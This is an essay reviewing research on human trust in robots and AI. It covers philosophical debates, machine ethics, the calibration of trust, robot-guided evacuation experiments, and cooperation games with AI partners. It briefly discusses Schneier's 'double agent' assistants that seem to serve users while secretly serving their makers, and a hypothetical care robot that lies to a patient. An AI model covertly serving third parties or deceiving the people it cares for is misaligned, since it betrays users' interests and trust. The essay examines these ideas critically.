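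This disagreement is partly about words. Kuipers uses the definition by Rousseau and colleagues, which bases trust on positive expectations of another's intentions "or behavior," so expecting good behavior is enough. Ryan would call the same attitude reliance. But he also worries that calling machines trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who make and use them, and this worry doesn't depend on the definition. If carmakers could blame a crash on the car's own decision, he argues, they would sacrifice safety to release cars sooner. He is right about the incentive, but it is less clear that the word "trustworthy" creates it, since people talk about a trustworthy ladder and still sue the manufacturer when a rung breaks.

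### Friends, services and double agents

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing a person's intentions, from social trust, which rests on the laws and security measures that constrain what strangers do. A passenger doesn't know the pilot but trusts the airline to put a trained and rested one in the cockpit. A diner can eat a stranger's cooking because the kitchen operates under a health code. Social trust is less intimate, but unlike interpersonal trust, it works for millions of people at once.

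English uses "trust" for both confidence in a friend and reliance on a service, and Schneier thinks this leads people to treat companies as friends when they are only services. He expects them to make the same mistake with AI, with worse results. People are inclined to think of a system that converses in ordinary language as a person, and a personal assistant that is present all day learns a great deal about its user. The company behind it may have interests that differ from the user's. If a chatbot recommends an airline, the user can't tell whether it found the best fare or whether its maker was paid for the recommendation. Schneier calls such systems double agents because they seem to work for the user while secretly working for their owners.

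He wants laws on transparency and safety, with penalties large enough to change what companies do. The laws would bind the people and companies that build and control AI, because a law addressed to the AI itself would repeat the category error. For personal assistants, he proposes that the company have a fiduciary duty, the legal duty that doctors, lawyers and accountants have to act in a client's best interest. He also wants publicly built models that anyone can run, as a counterweight to the corporate ones.

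A fiduciary duty is the nearest thing in law to benevolence. It can require a company to act as though it wished its customers well, even though it cannot make the company wish them well. Schneier also keeps the phrase "trustworthy AI", which Ryan would abolish. He uses it to mean AI whose behavior, limits, biases and goals people understand, and which won't secretly betray a user to someone else. Their disagreement about the word "trustworthy" matters little, because they agree about where responsibility lies.

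Law alone has trouble settling how machines should behave, though. The Waymo car in Santa Monica was within the speed limit before it braked for the girl, but the federal regulator still asked whether it had exercised appropriate caution. No statute can specify what appropriate caution requires in every situation, such as driving past double-parked cars, so regulators and courts have to interpret the phrase using the norms that people apply to careful drivers. Schneier is convincing about who should be held responsible when a machine behaves badly, but the institutions he describes also need those norms to decide whether it did.

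### Trust that people do not choose

Another reply holds that trust comes with relationships people find themselves in before they can assess the other party's qualifications. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology whom Ryan discusses, contrasts this picture with one in which separate individuals weigh the risks and then choose whether to enter a relationship. People sometimes trust despite good reasons not to, and sometimes can't bring themselves to trust someone who deserves it.

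The second picture is more open to trust in robots. People already live among machines and depend on them, so on Coeckelbergh's account they come to trust a robot as they get used to it, often without deciding to. A robot that appears to people as a social other can support what he calls virtual trust or quasi-trust, even if it isn't free and doesn't understand promises. He adds that cultures differ in how readily they accept robots and in what they expect of them, so people may trust the same robot in this way in one country but not in another.

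Ryan answers that people can say they trust an artifact, but that such trust is misplaced, because it rests on a false impression of what the machine is and hides the companies' responsibility. This is a fair reply on whether people should trust robots, since a confidence trickster also appears as a social other without deserving trust. But it does not answer Coeckelbergh's description of how trust arises, because misplaced trust is still trust. Ryan himself quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that deceivers attract trust often enough.

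Everyday speech supports Coeckelbergh's view. Viehoff (2023) observes that people talk without difficulty about trusting a map application or distrusting a robot vacuum cleaner, and that most subjects in experiments readily assess whether an AI system is trustworthy. Philosophers have mostly started from trust between persons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most of them would accept talk of trusting institutions or AI only if such trust shares important features with trust between persons. Everyday usage can't settle the matter, because common expressions can mislead, as when people say that the sun rises. But it does place some burden of proof on anyone who claims that most people misunderstand the word "trust".

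Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, accept most of the philosophical argument but doubt that it helps. They agree that robots have no free will and cannot bear blame. But people attribute human traits to things they deal with repeatedly, and robot designers exploit this, for example by making a robot hesitate or talk to itself before it acts. Telling people not to trust robots therefore won't stop them. They also reject the opposite policy of raising trust as far as possible so that people will use the product. They recommend finding the minimum trust a given task needs and designing for that. An engineer can use this advice without deciding whether people trust robots or only rely on them.

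Kuipers comes close to the reliance view in his account of today's AI. He compares trusting its decisions to trusting a climbing rope, because both depend on reliable performance by a single fixed criterion. People reason with several models of a situation and can ask which one suits it, whereas he thinks current systems mostly work within one. He suggests that corporations are at present clearer examples of artificial decision makers than AI systems. But he expects the rope comparison to become less apt as machines have to make and defend more nuanced judgments. People will then, he says, assess machines more as they assess one another, by reputation, observed behavior and evidence of ability, benevolence and integrity.

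Better judgment alone would not answer Ryan's objection, because a system could weigh a situation from six angles and still have no feelings or obligations. The word "defend" is more promising, since being answerable partly means giving reasons when challenged and changing course when those reasons turn out to be bad. A machine might learn to do that. But being answerable also means bearing the consequences, and the company would still have to bear them. If Kuipers's forecast comes true, people would have a reason to treat a machine as more than an object they rely on, like a rope, but it would not be a full party to the relationship.

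### Should anyone build moral machines?

Kuipers wants robots to follow norms, and one way to achieve this is to build machines that reason about norms. Researchers in machine ethics call such machines artificial moral agents and have offered several reasons for building them, including that people will trust robots more if the robots have moral competence. The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined and rejected all of these reasons in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*.

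They begin their discussion of public trust by separating acceptance from acceptability. People accept smartphones that track their location, but that doesn't make the tracking acceptable. They then ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust, and consider three answers, none of which requires a machine that reasons morally. If it is the algorithm, someone has to open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates like those Fairtrade provides for coffee.

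They add that machine ethicists contradict themselves by saying both that robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, and that the public should trust these robots. This objection is weaker, because Van Wynsberghe and Robbins admit that people trust other people who are unpredictable, and their own example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how that is possible. Its designers could not predict its next move, but they could be sure that the move would be legal. People could likewise be sure that a robot would never run into a patient, even if they could not predict its route through a crowded ward.

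The most useful distinction van Wynsberghe and Robbins draw is between working in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home needs training so that it is safe with residents, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, analyzes emergency calls and estimates from a caller's speech and breathing whether someone may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only informs the operator, who decides and remains responsible. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep Corti in that role. They want engineers to build safe robots and describe them as safe. They also propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills while academics study the issues.

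In a joint reply, a group of machine ethicists and commentators (Byford, Fossa and colleagues, 2019) distinguish implicitly ethical machines, which engineers design to avoid unethical consequences, from explicitly ethical ones, which engineers design to behave ethically. The philosopher James Moor gives the example of a cash machine that always pays out the right amount, as an honest clerk would, but contains no representation of honesty. An explicitly ethical machine would represent a moral principle and work out what that principle requires in a new situation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins in effect want only implicitly ethical machines.

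In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (not Mark Ryan) go through the critique reason by reason. They agree that a toaster doesn't need ethics merely because it can burn someone. But they argue that safety isn't enough when a machine could prevent harm but would do nothing, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. A robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take every dose of a medicine, even though she has the right to refuse. A person could often make the decision in such cases, as the operator does with Corti, but emergency braking doesn't leave enough time for that.

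That last point seriously weakens the advice to reserve moral roles for humans. Robbins later suggested enclosing machines in settings simple enough for them, much as a dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box. For self-driving cars, this would mean a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that such zones would leave people at risk from human drivers everywhere else, and that someone would eventually wander into one. Their first reply assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers, which is an empirical question, but their second is hard to dispute.

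Still, they show only that a human cannot always decide at the moment of action, which is less than they think. A car can respond in time without representing any moral principle if its engineers decided beforehand how much room to leave beside parked cars and how hard to brake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that the engineers then played the moral role. Whether the machine itself needs explicit moral concepts remains open, and the answer probably depends on how well engineers can foresee the situations it will meet.

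The case for the moratorium looks weak, though partly for a reason that its critics don't give. Formosa and Ryan argue that the dangers call for caution in particular settings, such as the care of children, and not for a general ban. They point out that a moral machine in a laboratory could hardly cause people to lose their own moral skills, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins would allow laboratory work and stop only sales. The bigger problem is that their ban depends on what a robot is said to do. A company could avoid it by selling a car that trades one person's risk against another's and describing the trade as a safety setting.

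The two sides are surprisingly close on trust. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is not a general reason for or against building moral machines. Moral reasoning might help people understand why a machine acts as it does, but it might also make the machine harder to predict. For example, a simple bomb explodes when it lands, while a weapon with ethical constraints may not explode if it detects a child. A care robot might also lie to a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, which could be kind but would hardly make the robot more trustworthy. So even defenders of machine ethics can't claim in general that it will win public trust. They have to make the claim about particular machines and users, where experiments can test it.

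Formosa and Ryan disagree with Mark Ryan about blame. They argue that because people do blame robots, people can also trust robots and feel let down by them. But this shows only that people have these attitudes, and Mark Ryan's claim was that the attitudes don't fit. Formosa and Ryan themselves warn that people tend to hold robots responsible even when the robots clearly lack the required agency, and so may blame a robot when they should blame its developer or owner. That evidence gives Mark Ryan's worry about diverted responsibility more support than he did.

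The opposite danger is that nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns and acts on its own, no one has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Mark Ryan replies that companies choose to sell these machines and must answer for them as they would for any other product. Formosa and Ryan would fill the gap by regulation. The law can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite she could not have prevented, and a compulsory tax or insurance scheme could make the users of self-driving cars pay jointly for the risks they impose on others.

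Compensation may not satisfy victims who want a particular person punished, but a compensation fund shows that a society can assign liability for a machine without first deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. The condition that holds up best in this debate is that somebody must be answerable for a machine before people have good reason to make themselves vulnerable to it, and for now that has to be a person or a company.

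## The view that trust should match what a machine can do

Even when a company is answerable for a machine, users still have to decide many times a day whether to do what the machine suggests. A ship's officer can rely on the navigation system or check it against the lights on shore. A nurse can accept a robot's tray of pills or read the labels first. The calibration view of these decisions comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Supporters of this view want people's trust in a machine to match what it can do, not to rise or fall in general.

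### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Many later researchers start from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, and it doesn't need to have good intentions. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so it differs from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still do a job by hand because switching the controller on would take longer.

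Misuse means relying on automation for a task it can't do adequately. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. Lee and See attribute both partly to poor calibration, a mismatch between a person's trust and what the machine can do. A person may trust the machine more than its capability warrants, which is called overtrust, or less, which is called distrust.

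Someone's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a machine goes from excellent to poor and its user's trust barely changes, resolution is low. They also add specificity, which is high when people trust particular functions at particular moments. A single trust score for a car would miss, for example, that its driver trusts it to stay in its lane on a dry highway but not in snow, and never trusts it to notice a stopped truck.

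Performance affects trust, but not always in proportion. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, which operators could learn to work around. People also trusted a machine less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it improved. And they stop watching a machine that seldom fails. In one flight simulation, participants were substantially better at detecting later failures after they took back a monitoring task for ten minutes.

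Lee and See advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust," which includes showing users how a machine has performed and where it does badly. They think a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better because people can understand it well enough to use it properly. They would also give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. This is a sensible exception, since a passenger can't assess emergency braking while the car is braking. People have to judge how far to trust the car beforehand, when a passenger decides whether to get in or a city decides whether to allow the car on its streets.

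### How reliable a machine has to be

Decision theory can show how capable a machine must be to be worth relying on. Suppose that relying on it brings a gain G when it is right and a loss L when it is wrong, and that not relying on it brings neither. If the machine is right with probability p, the expected result of relying on it is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(G + L).

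If G and L are both 1, the threshold is 1/2, so a machine that is right slightly more than half the time deserves to be relied on. If G is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 99/100. A robot in a nursing home might bring the correct item 95 percent of the time.

| Item | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Threshold | Expected result at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drink | 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.90 |
| A medicine | 1 | 99 | 99% | −4.00 |

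Whether this robot deserves trust depends on the task. Residents should rely on it for drinks, but nobody should rely on it for medicines without checking. The threshold also falls if people can reduce the loss from a mistake. When a nurse reads each label before handing over the medicine, most mistakes cause only a minute's delay, and 95 percent is good enough.

In an emergency, doing nothing can also cause harm. If not relying on the machine has value b, the threshold becomes (L + b)/(G + L). With G at 1 and L at 99, lowering b from 0 to −50 reduces the threshold from 99 percent to 49 percent. When the alternative is another guide, such as an exit sign, and the gains and losses are the same, people should follow whichever is more likely to be right.

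Consistent with this rule, a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes overtrust in a robot as underestimating the possible loss, the chance of a mistake, or both. When a robot must be very reliable, the chance of a mistake is hard to judge from experience. A robot that is right 99 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 299 independent deliveries without an error. A nurse would therefore need to see about 300 deliveries without an error before she could be fairly confident that the robot did better than that. When the stakes are high, users mostly have to depend on other people's tests.

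### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people take a robot's past mistakes into account. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), published by GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute where Robinette worked, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the real purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which for some volunteers first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled out a survey and read a magazine article.

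Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. In the main experiment, 26 people chose between the two exits, and all of them followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016) reported that two others stayed in the room and that the researchers excluded two more for unrelated reasons.

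Robinette and colleagues then tested worse failures with 16 more people. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 people in the extra tests followed it.

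The main experiment doesn't show that everyone overtrusted the robot, since half of them had seen it work properly and it was pointing to an exit. The better evidence of poor calibration is that the 13 who had seen it fail behaved exactly like the 13 who hadn't, which looks like low resolution. But following is a yes-or-no act, so some of those who had seen it fail may have trusted the robot less and still trusted it enough to follow it when there was smoke in the hallway.

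In another defense, a commenter on Schneier (2016), *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, argued that the robot was labeled as a guide for emergencies, so leading people to a conference room wasn't its main job. This would be a reasonable use of what Lee and See call specificity, except that both jobs require finding the way around a building. Participants themselves mostly said they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray.

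### Obeying the robot or the experimenter

People may also have followed the robot because they were in an experiment. Robinette and colleagues raised this possibility, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. Participants might have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) cites another experiment in which participants regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers. If that happened here, the 26 were justifiably trusting a university not to harm them.

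A test on passersby avoids part of this problem. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a secure student dormitory, where it asked people to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people on their own let it in, but 10 of 14 groups did. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, 15 participants suspected the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in. Taking part in a laboratory study can't explain why they did. But most people on their own refused, so the experiment doesn't show that people obey robots automatically.

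Later evacuation studies have repeated part of the 2016 result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off an unexpected smoke alarm during a physical experiment with 112 people, and about 95 percent followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The study mainly compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, so it confirms that people comply but is weaker evidence on whether a robot's earlier mistakes affect compliance. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered virtual-reality replication of a physical study. Participants' exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched the original.

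Online simulations have given different results. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports one that varied whether the robot had made an earlier mistake and whether a crowd ran the other way. It also compared a single robot that led people all the way to the exit with several robots that pointed the way from fixed positions.

| Situation | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
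|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

Here people did hold an earlier mistake against the robot, and they paid even more attention to what other people were doing. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a related simulation in which people were more likely to follow the robot instead of the crowd when it explained its directions. Wagner says his laboratory's physical checks of its simulations have had mixed results. He also concedes that it is hard to make a fake emergency convincing when people know they are in a study.

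The physical experiments therefore give good evidence that people in a building without a crowd will usually go where a robot points. The more worrying claim, that they do so however badly it has performed, rests mainly on 13 people in the main experiment of 2016 and a few in the extra tests. Other tasks provide better evidence of overtrust. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had warned them that the robot's advice could be wrong, and it was in fact random.

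Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act like authority figures, with flashing lights and forceful gestures, because a robot can't save people who ignore it. But an authoritative manner makes people more likely to follow a robot whether or not it is leading them the right way. Wagner's first principle is that a robot must do no harm, and he would rather have no evacuation robots than ones that increase the risk. His advice on manner is therefore safe only if developers first make sure that the robot doesn't increase the risk.

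### Moral conduct without an agreed score

To calibrate trust, people need a measure of what the machine does. Evacuation researchers can count a robot's wrong turns, and researchers could also count some moral conduct. An auditor could record how often a care robot repeats something a resident told it in confidence. In games where people choose their partners, experimenters can measure how often a machine cooperates and compare that with how often people expect it to. For conduct like this, people can calibrate moral trust in much the same way as performance trust.

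When people disagree about what a robot should do, nobody can calculate how often it acts correctly until someone decides who is right. Suppose a resident refuses her medicine and wants the robot to stop reminding her, but her daughter wants it to continue. Lee and See include integrity among the grounds for trust, but they use Mayer and colleagues' definition, which leaves the choice of principles to the person who trusts. The resident and her daughter could therefore predict the robot's behavior equally well and still be justified in trusting it to different degrees.

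A defender of calibration can accept this and tell both of them what the robot will do, so that each can decide how far to trust it. Haring lists how to present a robot's integrity to users as an open question, and an honest prediction of its behavior would be a reasonable start. But the robot still has to act when the resident says no, and predicting the action doesn't justify it.

The threshold rule similarly leaves open whose losses to count. Suppose a passenger gains 1 if a car's risky shortcut succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Her threshold is 50 percent. If people on the street would also lose 98 when it fails, the total loss is 99 and the threshold rises to 99 percent. She could know exactly how reliable the car is, apply the rule correctly to her own interests and still treat everybody else badly.

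People's trust can also be perfectly calibrated when a machine treats them badly. If a care robot sends residents' conversations to an advertiser and the residents all know it, their distrust is accurate. The claim that the robot should stop rests on a norm, not on whether their trust is accurate. Lee and See come closest to addressing this when they say that trust also depends on a machine's purpose, which they connect with benevolence. But they describe purpose as what the designer intended, which doesn't help with the double agents Schneier warns about, because their designers intend them to serve someone other than the user.

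### Two designs for a care robot

Suppose a nursing home wants a robot that delivers medicines, reminds residents to take them and calls a nurse when someone falls. A designer who favors calibration would measure each function separately and show the results to the staff. If the robot delivered the right medicine 99.5 percent of the time but noticed only 90 percent of falls, nurses would know to keep making their night rounds. Robinette said in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (Bioscience Technology, 2016) that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them, so this robot would warn the staff when a hallway was too dark for its camera. Nurses would regularly take over some deliveries to stay alert. Since warnings didn't stop people from following random advice in the UC Merced study, the designer would also have to observe whether nurses checked the labels.

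A designer who holds the norm view would first ask residents, relatives and nurses what they expect of anyone who enters a bedroom. They might say that a visitor should knock, keep confidences and accept a refusal unless someone is in danger. The designer would build the robot to meet these expectations and explain its actions when challenged, then ask the same people whether they found its behaviour acceptable.

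Most of this could go into one robot, but the designers would disagree about how friendly it should be. The norm designer would see a friendly greeting as part of treating residents decently. The calibration designer would worry that people who like the robot will stop checking its deliveries. The column in Communications of the ACM advises designers, at least in some cases, to avoid features that lead people to see a robot as human.

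The two designers would also respond differently to a resident who refuses medicine. The calibration designer would have the robot call a nurse, because nobody has measured how well the robot judges such cases. The norm designer would object that calling a nurse reveals something the resident may have wanted to keep private, so the robot needs a norm about when to call. She is right, and the calibration designer would have to adopt such a norm. But she would need his measurements just as much, because a courteous robot can still bring the wrong pills.

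Neither designer could learn much from existing research about how frail residents would react. Gul and colleagues reviewed studies from 2013 to 2024 on older adults' trust in assistive robots and found that most used questionnaires or interviews in laboratories, many with healthy people who had no age-related disability.

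## Do people cooperate with machines as they do with people?

Questionnaires show what people say about trusting a machine, but not what they would risk on one. Economists study that risk with games played for real money, in which a player may lose money by cooperating. These games bear on the first step in Kuipers's argument, that cooperation needs trust. If cooperation with machines also needs trust, people who distrust them should refuse to cooperate with them.

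In many experiments, people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, a drop researchers call the machine penalty. Much of the evidence points to a cause other than distrust.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People cooperate more with a machine that can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that Crandall and colleagues (2018) let a machine send its human partners preprogrammed messages. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding. Mutual cooperation roughly doubled and came close to the level between two people.

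Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) paired people with a human or a bot (a software player) in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) explain in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that the bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people were told they were playing with a bot.

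*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan with the 604 American participants in a 2021 experiment by Jurgis Karpus and others. Each person played one game, once and without talking, against a human or an AI system. Some played the Prisoner's Dilemma and others a simple trust game. In the trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

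The two roles test different things. A first player who cares only about points should go ahead if she thinks the chance of a fair response is above 3/7, or about 43 percent, so her choice depends on how she expects her partner to respond. The second player faces no uncertainty, because his partner has already taken the risk. He decides only whether to give up 30 points to repay her.

The Americans expected an AI partner to cooperate about as often as a human one, so distrust can't explain why they cooperated less with the AI. In Kuipers's terms, the humans were the untrustworthy party. They felt bad about exploiting a human partner but not about exploiting a machine.

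Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese participants cooperated with machines as much as with humans and felt much the same about exploiting either. They had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, though perhaps less. Their result means that the machine penalty is not a fixed feature of human psychology, but two countries are too few to show what produces it.

One reason for the lack of guilt may be that no person seems to lose money when a machine does. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested this with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its winnings than when they knew that nobody would. The paper also reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments, which differed drastically in what happened to the machine's money and what players knew about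 it. Participants in those experiments may therefore have treated machines differently from people partly because they thought nobody would receive the machine's money.

This makes the results harder to apply to robotaxis. A driver who cuts in front of one delays a passenger and costs a company money, but may see only an empty driver's seat.

### Bots that returned more than people did

People could also pass over a machine because they don't notice how well it behaves. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 675 people played a version of the trust game in which players compete to be trusted. In each round, a selector with 10 points can ask two candidates a question and read their answers. The selector then gives all 10 points to one candidate or keeps them, and each candidate decides what share to return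 if chosen, without knowing the selector's choice. The chosen candidate receives 30 points and returns that share.

The players formed new groups of three every round, and selectors saw the candidates only as A and B, so a candidate could hardly build a reputation with a particular selector. In the mixed societies, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The researchers gave each bot the rules and a personality but no strategy, and the bots couldn't remember earlier rounds.

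In the first study, nobody told the players that some candidates were bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the human candidates in the same societies returned 11.4. A selector who always chose bots would have nearly doubled her money, while one who always chose humans would have gained very little. The bots were also easy to recognize, since their messages averaged 120 characters and the humans' only 48.

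But when selectors invested, they chose a human 53 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. Another choice would have paid them more in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent in societies without bots.

Jiang and colleagues found the cause by asking selectors how many points they expected candidates to return. At first, selectors judged the human candidates fairly accurately. By the last round, they expected 13.7 points from a human, but humans were returning 9.7. They also expected about 13.7 from a bot, far less than bots returned. The selectors had noticed that candidates were often generous, but they wrongly attributed some of the bots' generosity to the humans. Among candidates from whom a selector expected the same return, the researchers found no sign that the selector avoided bots.

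The second study told all players that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the societies an icon showed which ones were. Without icons, selectors again chose humans and bots equally often. With icons, they chose humans 59 percent of the time in the first two rounds, a machine penalty, but only 42 percent in the last five. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a human. They still underestimated the bots by almost 2 points, but they now lost 2.7 points a round to poor choices instead of 3.9.

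Disclosure therefore hurt the bots at first and helped them later. The icons let selectors connect what they had learned to the right kind of partner, which is the kind of calibration Lee and See recommend. Selectors did not prefer the bots for good conduct alone, because they couldn't reward it without knowing who had behaved well. This supports Kuipers's point that norms must help people recognize trustworthy partners, and it gives honest companies a reason to want clear labels.

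Selectors learned a rule about the bots as a category. The bots' consistency made this easier, and the rule held because all the bots ran on the same model and none changed its behavior. The trust-based defectors that Han and colleagues modeled cooperate until a partner trusts them and then defect, so they would have exploited selectors who relied on such a rule.

### One conversation before the game

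Players in that experiment could exchange only one question and one answer before each decision, and their groups changed every round. Anwar and Georgalos let people talk for longer and play several rounds with the same partner. Their 234 participants, recruited at two British university laboratories, each played seven Prisoner's Dilemma games. In each round, players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average.

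Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, while the others played against another participant. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

| Partner | When players could chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Never | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

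One conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. People allowed to talk cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human. Their cooperation rate was about 8 points higher with the AI, but this difference was just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

Chat mainly changed what the humans did. The AI behaved similarly throughout, and in every condition it began at least 90 percent of games by cooperating. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of the games without chat, and the human defected first in nearly all of those.

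The design weakens some of these comparisons. Anwar and Georgalos ran out of volunteers at Lancaster, so they held the games without chat and the games between humans in Birmingham. Both main comparisons are therefore between people at different universities. That could hardly explain a 35-point jump, but it might explain an 8-point gap. Participants also had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with a human. No two humans played without chat, so the experiment shows that there was no penalty when people could chat, but not whether chat removed one.

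Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. These figures combine the humans' messages with the AI's, and the figure for promises mostly shows that the AI kept its word. In the chats before the first round, the players made 441 conditional promises of the form "I'll cooperate if you do," of which humans made only about 23, according to the researchers' percentages.

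### Why the results disagree

Other recent experiments still find that people cooperate less with machines. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, with the same rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1 as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example. They presented the opponents as a human, a program that followed fixed rules and a large language model, but GPT-4 Turbo made all the decisions. Participants cooperated in 54 percent of rounds with the supposed human and about 48 percent with each opponent presented as a machine. Most of the gap came from the 15 men. With so few participants, this result is weak evidence on its own, but Anwar and Georgalos cite three larger research efforts from 2025 that also found less cooperation when people knew they faced an AI.

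None of this contradicts the British result directly, because players in Jiang and Yang's experiment could not talk. A harder case comes from Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Their experiment had 1,152 participants, who exchanged messages with a partner before every round. In the version that gave the main results, the researchers told players whether their partners were human. The machine partners had one of three personalities:

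- Cooperative agents tried to help the human and practically always cooperated.
- Selfish agents tried to maximize their own points and usually defected.
- Fair agents weighed their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own. They usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so.

Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents kept all their promises. People often agreed to cooperate and then defected, and they did so more often when the partner was a machine. Talking with a machine is therefore not enough to make people cooperate with it as much as they would with a person.

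Wang's participants met a new partner in each of their ten rounds, so a player who cheated a cooperative agent never had to face it again. But in the British experiment, a player who cheated GPT-5.2 usually had to deal with its response in the next round.

| Experiment | Several rounds with the same partners | Conversation | Cooperation with a declared machine, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
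| Karpus and colleagues | No | No | Lower in the US, equal in Japan |
| Jiang, Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Lower |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Lower with cooperative and selfish agents, equal with fair ones |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | Equal or slightly higher |

On this evidence, the penalty is most likely to disappear when people can both reach an agreement and expect to suffer for breaking it. The experiments in the table fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they also used different AI models, payoffs and populations. The fair agents are an exception, since people treated them as well as they treated humans even though these agents couldn't retaliate against the same person either.

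Wang and colleagues attribute this to norms. Players who met fair agents thought that most other players were cooperating with the agents, and this belief correlated with a player's own cooperation more strongly than anything else the researchers measured. Players who met cooperative agents disagreed about whether others were reciprocating the agents' cooperation or exploiting it. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers asked about these beliefs after the games, when players may have assumed that others had acted as they had.

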